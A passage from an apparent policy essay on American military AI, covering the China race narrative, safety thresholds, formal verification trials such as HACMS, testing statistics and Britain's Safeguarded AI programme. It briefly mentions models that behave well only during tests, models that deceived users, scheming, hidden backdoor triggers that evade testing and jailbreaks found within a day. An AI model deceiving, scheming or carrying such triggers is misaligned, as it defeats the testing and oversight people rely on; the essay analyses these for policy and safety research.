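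Katzke and Futerman's argument is much weaker against the January strategy. Hegseth wanted better targeting, planning and office software, which could help American forces without threatening to leave China defenceless. A race to adopt such tools can cause accidents and misjudgements, but it need not give China a reason to strike first. Officials blur this distinction when they justify buying ordinary software quickly by saying that the country is in a decisive race.

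### What is known of Chinese military views

The case for speed depends on what China's armed forces would do if the United States slowed down. In Memorandum 11, Trump claimed that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He offered no evidence for this in the memorandum, and the public record on Chinese military thinking is more mixed.

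The most relevant evidence comes from Chinese defence journals. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of articles on AI and warfare. Many of the Chinese experts expected AI to be central to future wars, but they doubted that current systems were trustworthy enough and complained of technical obstacles to using them. American test engineers have much the same worries. However, the articles predate today's strongest models, and writers in open journals may have little influence on commanders, whose advice to the leadership is secret.

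Official statements are easier to find but harder to interpret. Chinese diplomats argued in a 2021 position paper that weapons using AI should remain under human control. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China gave up little by making either statement, and neither gave outsiders a way to check what its forces do.

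The Chinese military's procurement records are better evidence of its ambitions. According to The Decoder, Georgetown researchers analysed thousands of its published requests and found interest in AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking, target acquisition and deepfake disinformation. The requests support the American claim that China is moving quickly, but they do not show how much testing its officers require before accepting a system, or whether their advisers worry about losing control of AGI.

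What Chinese civilians say is sometimes a poor guide to what the Chinese military thinks. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, has compared the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos to nuclear weapons, but he sells protection against hackers. Fudan University in Shanghai published *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of Memorandum 11, within three weeks of the memorandum's signing. The paper shows that Chinese experts are reading American policy closely, but it doesn't reveal what Chinese officers think. People in China who want their own forces to test AI less can now point out that the American defence secretary has told his commanders to accept imperfect alignment.

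## The case against the national security framing

Advocates of speed start from the premise that the United States is in a race with China. Critics from safety engineering, law and international relations dispute that premise or fear its consequences. Some argue that believing it leads armed forces to accept worse systems than they once would have. Others argue that repeated talk of a race may start one.

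### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the engineering objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises large technology companies. They argue that American institutions worked out during the Cold War how much risk to accept from dangerous technology, and that AI developers are now substituting weaker standards of their own.

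A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act and below which society may accept the risk. It depends on risk tolerance, the amount of risk that people will bear for a benefit. Khlaaf and Myers West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later worked on commercial reactors. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he thought was about the risk people accept in routine living. His design target was one death a year for every 100 million people.

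Engineers turn a threshold into a requirement for a particular safeguard. Suppose a chemical plant has a dangerous pressure surge every two years, and its regulator will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 10,000 years. The plant will have 5,000 surges in that time, so its shutdown system may fail in at most one of them, or 0.02%. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale that engineers use for such requirements, on which this system would need level 3:

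| Safety integrity level | How often the safeguard may fail when needed | How much it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Starr also thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave others, such as elected representatives and regulators, to choose the threshold for accepting them. He observed that autocracies and military organisations worry mostly about disasters that threaten the whole society, while democracies also give weight to each individual's chance of being harmed. An official who accepts more accidents because they think losing to China would be worse is reasoning as Starr said autocracies and military organisations do.

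Khlaaf and Myers West say AI developers have redefined the terms engineers use to apply thresholds. To an engineer, safety means that a system does not cause unacceptable harm where it is used, but developers often use the word to mean alignment or keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. Engineers write a safety case to show that a system meets a threshold that has already been set, but Google DeepMind's safety framework describes using a safety case to set the target. Other developers propose to show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be.

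The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. It originally meant a staged attack on an organisation's defences, but AI companies use it to mean probing a model for harmful answers, usually with no particular application in mind. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific design against requirements for that kind of aircraft rather than certifying vehicles in general.

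Khlaaf and Myers West then argue that defence has adopted the weaker methods. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was meant to determine how to evaluate large AI models for military use, chose to evaluate general capabilities. The department followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also cite press reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used language models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic. Another Israeli program estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile-phone data, which missed children without phones. Errors accumulate when one program feeds another. If transcription, translation and identification are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

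Most of these steps are easy to check because Starr published his thresholds and the developers published their frameworks. The last step, from the new vocabulary to weaker military requirements, is an inference. Khlaaf and Myers West identify no system that an official approved because of a redefined safety case, and they acknowledge that little is known about software testing in the Pentagon's new unit. Wartime urgency could explain the Israeli examples without any influence from AI developers.

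The older thresholds were also looser for software than the comparison with reactors suggests. MIL-STD-882E, which Khlaaf and Myers West cite as a source of thresholds, sets no maximum failure rate for software, so an army could have fielded a poorly understood language model if the responsible officials had formally accepted the risk.

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy supports their argument better than anything available when they wrote. His phrase "imperfect alignment" borrows the developers' term, and he doesn't say what rate of accidents is acceptable. But he has little need to redefine safety when he can let a board waive requirements openly.

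Developers can reply that new hazards need new measures. Traditional hazard analysis starts from what a system is supposed to do, so it can easily overlook a model that helps a stranger design a pathogen or behaves well only during tests. Khlaaf and Myers West consider much of this speculative, although CNAS has since described commercial models that deceived users in realistic conditions. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability evaluations can be useful when engineers combine them with systematic safety methods. Apollo Research's proposal to include scheming in ordinary military testing is one way to do this.

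The reply is right in principle, but an office with 30 days to field a new model will probably rely on whatever evidence is ready. Companies often publish capability results on the day of release, but a hazard analysis of the model in a particular headquarters takes weeks to write.

A harder dispute is whether to judge AI against human performance. If tired analysts mistake more lorries for missile launchers than a program does, a commander could argue that refusing to use the program leads to more deaths. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The human error rate still seems relevant, since people would have to identify the vehicles if the program didn't. But it is not enough on its own, because every copy of a program can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas analysts' mistakes vary.

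Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that low military standards could become a precedent for civilian uses such as policing and energy. But civilian standards could just as easily influence military ones. The document they cite for the link between the two is about NATO's use of civil standards, and the group reviewing MIL-STD-882E has considered replacing parts of it with civilian standards.

### Commercial models in military systems

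The second argument would hold even if everyone agreed on what safety meant. Companies train commercial models largely on public data and for every kind of customer, and the version an army buys may be closely related to the one on public sale. An adversary can study the public version freely and might even influence the model's training data. Weapons builders normally try to control who supplies a component and who can examine it. By those standards, a commercial model would not belong in a targeting system, because its origins are uncertain and adversaries can examine a close relative of it.

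Khlaaf and Myers West add that general training gives a model abilities its military use does not require, and these give it more ways to fail. Personal information in the training data could also help an adversary build its own surveillance and targeting tools. Outsiders can check very little of this, because companies keep their training data secret and armed forces classify how they use the models.

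The evidence comes mainly from published experiments in which security researchers recovered training data from models and showed that outsiders could tamper with large public data sets. The experiments used civilian technology, so they establish that the weakness exists but not how often an enemy could exploit it in a military system. Khlaaf and Myers West also quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. The Navy's current strategy nevertheless calls for language models on warships.

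Defenders of commercial models can point out that armed forces have depended on commercial chips and operating systems for decades, and manage the weaknesses by isolating networks and limiting what each program can do. A model built only for the military would be expensive and probably less capable, and far fewer people would have looked for its faults. Congress also chose to manage the weaknesses when it ordered a security framework for military AI in the 2026 defence act.

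This answer is good for everything around the model, such as the network it runs on and the people who can use it, but less convincing for the model itself. Engineers can usually trace a flaw in an operating system to the faulty code, repair it and let the buyer check the repair. Nobody can yet inspect a large model's parameters and confirm that they contain no hidden fault. The argument therefore supports strict limits on what a commercial model may do in a weapon system, much as JASON recommended for neural networks in 2017, but it does not justify keeping such models out of every military office.

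### Can talk of a race start one?

Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when people move an issue out of ordinary politics by declaring it a threat. In this theory, as Guo and Zhang (2026) explain in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, an issue becomes a security matter when someone succeeds in presenting it as a threat to survival that requires extraordinary measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that the audience, such as a legislature or the public, also has to accept the claim. It suggests that abstract threats are easier to securitise because people have no direct experience to set against them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the result for AI policy, in which a choice with several reasonable answers becomes a yes-or-no question of national survival.

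In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, concluded that American actors had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Further extracts appear in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might one day give the leading country a permanent advantage, but he worries that describing AI as too powerful for a rival to possess encourages everyone to hurry and neglect safety. He also doubts that deterrence can be stable when officials disagree about whether superintelligence is near. He suggests that mutual assured destruction might not have worked if leaders had held very different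 beliefs about what nuclear weapons could do.

A country's beliefs about its rival could be enough to start a race. In the earlier example, based on Abraham and colleagues' model, hastily built AGI lowers each country's payoff by 4. If a country assigns probability *p* to its rival accelerating, holding back is worth 7(1 − *p*) on average and accelerating is worth 6(1 − *p*) + 3*p*. Accelerating becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds one quarter. A lobbyist who persuaded officials that the probability was 40% instead of 10% would change their decision even if the rival had done nothing.

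The argument fails if a country gains by accelerating regardless of what its rival does, because its beliefs about the rival then don't affect its decision. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning therefore applies best to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a later paper, traces who spread the idea of an AI race with China. American alarm began in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies soon warned of a historic contest. Also in 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later decided that this was a sales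 pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead.

This history shows that many people who promote the story profit from it, though they may also believe it. It also shows that the story can be used to support opposite policies. Anthropic cited competition with China to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology abroad. Officials may therefore often use the story to justify decisions they have reached for other reasons.

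The public evidence suggests, but does not prove, that China is not racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, the government's main plan for AI focuses on spreading the technology through industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions it, but only as something to explore. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that they saw no sign of a large state project to build AGI. A secret military programme would not appear in published plans, and Rendall and colleagues claim only that China does not obviously behave in public as if it were racing.

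There is less evidence that talk of a race prevents cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention the exclusion of Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes, but American officials may have had other reasons for keeping them out. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai gave more direct evidence, saying that the opening of the American AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is only one person's account, but it describes the effect that critics fear.

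Guo and Zhang, however, found no sign of a race among the leading terms in official American AI policy texts. They analysed texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025, linking terms that tended to appear within 15 words of each other. In the American texts, the terms with the most links were "risk", "AI", "right" and "privacy", and "safety" was most strongly associated with "robustness" and "reliability". These are terms that regulators and engineers use. The sample included President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has revoked, so the findings may not reflect current policy.

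The central term in the Chinese texts was *anquan*, which means both safety and security and was most strongly associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that governments fail to coordinate partly because they use the same words for different things. If so, American officials could stop talking about a race and still find it hard to agree with China on what AI safety means. Guo and Zhang did not test whether talk of a race leads states to behave as if they are in one.

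The critics also disagree among themselves. Rendall and colleagues oppose a race largely because it could lead to people losing control of superintelligence. Khlaaf and Myers West regard such warnings as part of the problem, because developers use them to claim authority over what counts as safe. Securitisation theory partly supports Khlaaf and Myers West, since a warning that AI could destroy humanity is itself an attempt to securitise AI.

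### Rivalry and arms control before AI

The obvious objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the United States and China were military rivals before anyone spoke of an AI race. He has partly conceded this. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's. In 2025 he and Loke called competition between the two countries inevitable for now.

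The reply answers the claim that the whole rivalry is an invention, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that China is not racing to build superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars make a similar distinction. They tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because the technology has so many uses, but agree that an arms race could develop in its military applications. Even there, the race metaphor can mislead. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare object that military AI has no finish line and that knowledge of how to build it leaks quickly, which also limits how much time a lead gives for safety testing.

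British critics are more concerned about the effects of the arms race metaphor than its accuracy. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that the metaphor is powerful because it can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. So far, the United States has acted less consistently than that prediction implies. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Congress responded to the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project with a steering committee.

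The security framing has also produced some safety rules. Congress put its testing requirements for military AI into a defence act, and it might never have passed them as a separate bill. Cold War governments negotiated arms control through their security establishments while still regarding each other as threats. The United States shared information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a rival's loss of control would have endangered Americans too. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* likewise argues that self-preservation could make cooperation on AI possible where formal regulation fails. Transformer itself noted a report that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI.

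Whether officials have a reason to talk to Beijing therefore depends on what they think the threat is. They do if they fear an AI system that nobody can control, but if they fear only a Chinese lead, they have a reason to keep what they know to themselves.

Arms control for AI would still be harder than limiting missiles, which inspectors can count. Kreps and colleagues' collection judged its traditional forms unsuitable for AGI and proposed new arrangements, among them an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. Rendall and colleagues place more hope in joint safety research, starting by including Chinese experts in existing international forums. They think every state has an incentive to share solutions to alignment, since none wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. But security officials may refuse to share a method that makes models follow instructions more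 reliably, because it would also make the models more useful to a rival's army.

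## Can safety be proved for general AI systems?

The main American and British rules on military AI require evidence of safety, such as realistic tests or a safety case, and an official decides whether it is good enough. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, lets officials formally accept a risk that engineers have failed to remove, which implies that the Pentagon does not expect proof that accidents cannot happen.

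Some researchers want a provable guarantee, which is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a system cannot cause a particular harm or that the probability of that harm stays below a set figure. The demand comes mainly from civilian scientists and from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the Pentagon.

### Guarantees of performance and guarantees of safety

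DARPA often uses the word "guarantee", but mostly about performance. In *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), a call for research proposals, it sought "mathematical guarantees on performance of generative AI" and conceded that methods for guaranteeing what AI can and cannot do "do not currently exist". The programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, told DARPA (2024) that he wanted to know how to ensure that AI systems "will have the properties needed to solve various problems". On the programme's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, the agency hopes that people who use AI in high-stakes situations will "have confidence in predicting their performance". It would help a commander to know in advance that a model will identify 92% of vehicles correctly, but this would not guarantee that the model will never mark an ambulance as a target.

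Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, ask for much more. They say proof is the only way to be sure that people can control AGI. Under their proposal, powerful computers would run only programs that came with a machine-checkable proof that they obeyed agreed safety rules. Drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA would need similar proofs before they acted. This would let people check an AI system's proofs without trusting the system, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

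In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also said that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds better than it supports requiring proof, because drug regulators get their numbers from trials on patients rather than from mathematical proofs.

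*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) takes a broader view of what counts as a guarantee, accepting a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They would require developers to show that systems above some level of risk or capability stay within that limit. This resembles the proposed national security case, except that the developer would have to derive a number from a mathematical model.

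### What a proof consists of

Suppose a drone patrols a straight road one kilometre long. Once a second, an autopilot proposes a move of up to 20 metres in either direction. The autopilot is a neural network that nobody fully understands, so engineers put a short program, the guard, between it and the motors. The guard passes on any move that would end on the road, and otherwise keeps the drone where it is.

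Formal verification of the guard needs a specification, a model and a proof:

- The specification is that the drone's position always lies between 0 and 1,000 metres.
- The model is that the drone's new position equals its old position plus the move that the guard allows.
- The proof is that the drone starts on the road and can never take a step off it. If it is on the road at one second, the guard either allows a move that ends on the road or orders no move. It is therefore still on the road a second later, and so on for ever.

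The proof covers every sequence of moves that the autopilot might propose, even if the autopilot is badly trained or an enemy controls it. Testers could never try them all. In real projects the programs and proofs are far longer, and software checks every step.

The proof assumes that the drone's position reading is exact, that the drone moves exactly as the guard orders, and that nobody has altered the guard. Engineers can relax the first two assumptions. If the satellite position may be wrong by up to 5 metres and the wind may push the drone up to 3 metres a second, they can change the guard to allow a move only if the reading plus the move lies between 8 and 992 metres, and otherwise to order the drone 20 metres back towards the middle. The proof then works again, because the two errors together cannot exceed the 8-metre margin.

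It still fails if an enemy broadcasts a false satellite signal that shifts the reading by 200 metres. The drone would fly away even though the proof is correct. The specification also covers only the drone's position, so a drone that crashed into a bus in the middle of the road would satisfy it.

### The HACMS trials

DARPA tried formal verification on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe the results in *The HACMS program*. They helped to run the programme, so they are not neutral judges, but they made much of the code for the programme's quadcopter public.

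The researchers worked on a small commercial quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. They wanted to rule out the programming errors that let hackers in. DARPA hired professional hackers as a red team to attack the vehicles before the work started and again as it progressed. In each of the first three rounds, the red team had full knowledge of the design and source code.

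| Stage | Change to the software | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | None | Six weeks with the vehicles | They took over the quadcopter in flight |
| End of phase 1 | New quadcopter software, with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code | Six weeks to attack by wireless | They could not break in |
| End of phase 2 | A verified kernel separated critical software from an ordinary Linux system | Six weeks, plus administrator rights inside Linux | They could not disrupt the vehicles' operation |
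| End of phase 3 | Verified software kept the helicopter inside a set area | Malware from a disloyal maintenance worker or a tampered camera | The malware could not make it leave the area |

The kernel, seL4, is the core of an operating system. Its designers had proved that its code met their specification and that it could keep programs in separate compartments. In one test, the red team attacked the quadcopter from inside while it was flying. It destroyed the camera software, which ran in the Linux compartment, but the flight controls kept working. When the helicopter flew on the new code, its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

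The trials are strong evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, though they do not prove that it is secure. The red team that failed to compromise it in six weeks had found serious flaws in every vehicle before the work began.

Proving the seL4 kernel correct took far more work than writing it. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and the proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, the proof took 11, and building better tools took another nine. If the labour for the proof grew in proportion to the code, proving a million lines would take 1,100 person-years. Some programs are easier to verify. A verified compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, took only three person-years, partly because researchers could verify its stages one at a time. Fisher and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever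 verify all software so completely, and advised engineers to concentrate on the parts that protect everything else.

The researchers also assumed that the hardware was correct, and their proofs did not cover attacks by anyone with physical access to the vehicle. They proved that the quadcopter would act on every valid message that reached it, but jamming could stop messages from arriving.

The verified compiler shows why such exclusions matter. The programming researcher John Regehr tested several compilers with random programs and found errors in this one too, both in a part its author had not yet verified and in the author's description of the hardware. After six years of computer time, he had found no case where the verified part produced wrong code, although every other compiler he tested had such errors.

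The camera software is the part of HACMS that most resembles military AI. The researchers protected the aircraft from it but never proved that it interpreted images correctly. A neural network used to find missile launchers would run in the same unverified compartment. HACMS methods could stop it from steering the aircraft or accessing the weapons, but they could not ensure that it distinguished launchers from lorries.

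### How many trials would testing need?

The usual alternative to proof is to run many trials and count the failures. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Testers who see no failures in *n* trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

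| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one trial a minute, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | Nearly 6 years |

If testers see one failure in 30,000 trials, they can rule out only failure rates above about one in 6,300. They would need around 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to rule out rates above one in 10,000.

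Regulators use a figure of about one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures in airliners. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or some 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, it would take 340 years. Aircraft engineers therefore analyse the design as well as running trials, but a large neural network has little design to analyse.

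Smaller safety claims also need care. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a failure, which suggests that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. "Probably" here means about 63% confidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the distance without a failure. They also point out that other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars as they get used to them, and the earlier results would then no longer apply.

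The calculation fails when there is an adversary. Suppose a network that detects launchers fails only when a certain pattern of tape appears on the vehicle's roof, which happens in one image in 10 million. In 30,000 random trials, testers would have a 0.3% chance of seeing the pattern even once. An enemy who discovered it would put the tape on every launcher, and the network would miss nearly all of them. The trials measured how often the pattern appears by chance, so they can't be used to predict how often an enemy will use it.

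Such searches can succeed quickly. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone who tampers with a model might also plant a trigger that testers could not find without breaking a cryptographic code.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials by combining safeguards. If two detectors each fail at most once in 100 cases, and their failures are independent, they will fail together at most once in 10,000. Testers could then run about 300 trials on each detector instead of 30,000 on the pair. But they would have to know that the failures were independent, and independence is doubtful for two networks trained on similar pictures. Testing directly for rare joint failures would still require about 30,000 trials.

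### What AI Quantified could add

DARPA hopes mathematics can make each test more informative. Researchers in its AI Quantified programme try to predict how a model will do on new questions from its results on questions already tested. Some work on individual problems and others on whole classes of problems, such as logical reasoning. The most ambitious aim is to work out which kinds of model suit a class of problems before training any of them.

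DARPA planned two 18-month phases and told applicants to budget for a January 2025 start, so the work should finish around the beginning of 2028. It chose openly available models, such as Meta's Llama, for the evaluations. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework and run the tests.

The target for individual problems is a prediction within 5% of the test result. That would help an office choose between two models, but it wouldn't rule out rare disasters. A method that predicted 95% accuracy, or one error in 20, would meet the target for a model that scored 99%, or one error in 100. A weapons programme may care about one error in 10,000. The predictions also concern ordinary test questions, rather than the worst question an enemy could find.

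### The "guaranteed safe AI" design

Dalrymple and colleagues want to overcome the limits of testing by reasoning about what an AI system's actions would do in the world. Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how actions lead to outcomes. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI system against both and returns either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

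For example, an AI system might plan routes for supply convoys. The world model would have to cover the roads, the vehicles, the weather and what other drivers might do. The specification might require the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle to stay below one in 100,000 per journey. The verifier would reject any route unless it could show that, according to the world model, the route met this limit. The convoy's commander would not need to know how the AI system had produced the route.

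The verifier can produce results of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system obeys the specification for every input. The next strongest is a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. The weakest is an estimate of that limit that would become exact with unlimited computing time. Such an estimate can be wrong when someone relies on it, so "guarantee" seems too strong a word for it.

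How much a safety proof guarantees depends on how good the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options. The lowest is having no explicit model, and the highest is a model derived from the laws of physics. In between are simulators that nobody can inspect and, higher up, models that human experts have fully audited. They also give a formula for the effect of errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

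Over long periods, the guarantee is useful only if the error probability is very small. With one step a second and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the formula guarantees only a 70% chance of safety over an hour. With a one in a million chance, it guarantees 99.6%. These are lower limits, since many errors in the model would do no harm, but a buyer can rely only on the lower limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues support the case for theory with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better civil engineering has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system as well as testing it, but a weaker one for proof, because engineers improved bridges through better theory, spare strength and inspections, without proving that a bridge would survive every flood.

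### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds civilian research for the government, is paying for a practical test of these ideas. It started the programme in 2024 and has backed it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original plan, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Frontier models would help experts describe a system such as an electricity grid mathematically, and would search for proofs that an AI controller kept the risk of failure below a chosen figure. ARIA would fund the modelling tools, machine-learning research to produce controllers that a verifier could check, and trials in real organisations.

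Dalrymple also had a diplomatic aim. He thought governments might agree to use the most advanced AI only behind gatekeepers if the route to safe use of superhuman AI took less than 15 years and if AI with guarantees delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. He intended a successful demonstration to make both conditions believable.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the abilities he planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. He also thought he would probably select no team. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, cancelled the next round of trials on physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity.

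Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change: international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents to produce verified software and, later, verified designs for other critical systems. It is due to end in late 2027.

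The results so far are preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. This groundwork is useful but still some way from a working AI system with a guarantee. In 2026 ARIA also invited some teams to build and verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could, and others to attack such systems, much as in HACMS. ARIA expects to fund a small number of these projects and reviews applications quarterly.

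ARIA cancelled the strand that would have tested the hardest claim, that someone could train a high-performing AI controller for a complex system and prove it safe. A failed proof was not the reason ARIA changed course, and the claim remains open. Cybersecurity is urgent, and it is also the field where specifications are easiest to write.

### Writing down what counts as harm

Proof requires a precise specification, and much of what people most want from AI is hard to state precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues admit this, giving the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful would replace this problem with another, because nobody can reliably read a network's beliefs.

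Military rules raise the same difficulty. The rule "never recommend a civilian vehicle as a target" is hard to formalise because a program receives pixels, and no formula defines a civilian vehicle in pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a trained network could supply the meaning of such concepts inside a logical specification. The proof would then hold only when that network was right, and testers would have to establish how often it was. The law of war also forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and commanders must judge this case by case.

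The problem exists even in software, where everything is exact. An online commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepted that engineers could prove their own program secure, but asked how they could prove that it would never harm someone else's. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered fault in an old database server on the other side of the world. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover every such server and every fault in it.

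Advocates reply that many valuable specifications are easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with rules such as one that stops anyone without valid credentials from getting into a computer. Dalrymple and colleagues mention software that keeps a robot from colliding with things. A defence ministry could add that a weapon must not fire without an authorised command, or outside a stated area. These rules would prevent some terrible accidents, but they would not make a general-purpose model safe, because people use it for tasks that nobody has listed in advance.

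### Modelling the world

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, software-testing specialist Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the design moves the difficulty from the AI system to the world model. He would still need to be convinced that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. He gives the example of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA machines should make only sequences that come with a proof of safety for humans. Biologists do not know enough about the human body to write such a proof, and he thinks learning enough might take a thousand years.

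Dickson makes a similar point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, where he argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, a prover would lack accurate data about the starting conditions. Omohundro answered that physicists do know the fundamental laws behind everyday life and that each branch of engineering has its own reliable models. He is right about bridges and circuits, but nobody can calculate what a virus will do in a lung from the laws of particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

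They give three answers to the wider objection. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model produces a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Second, every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them visible. Third, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.

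The first two answers are good, though they give more assurance of honesty than of safety. The third is less convincing, because a dangerous system might have an accurate model that no human could audit. An attacker also needs to predict the results of only one workable plan, whereas a verifier has to consider everything that might go wrong.

People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model list everything a person might do, without predicting which they will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system stays safe in every case. This works for the drone on the road, where the wind may blow in any direction up to a known strength. For people, a short list will omit something, and a long one may leave the verifier unable to prove anything useful. For example, a convoy planner that must allow for any driver swerving at any moment could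 satisfy its specification only by never sending the convoy out.

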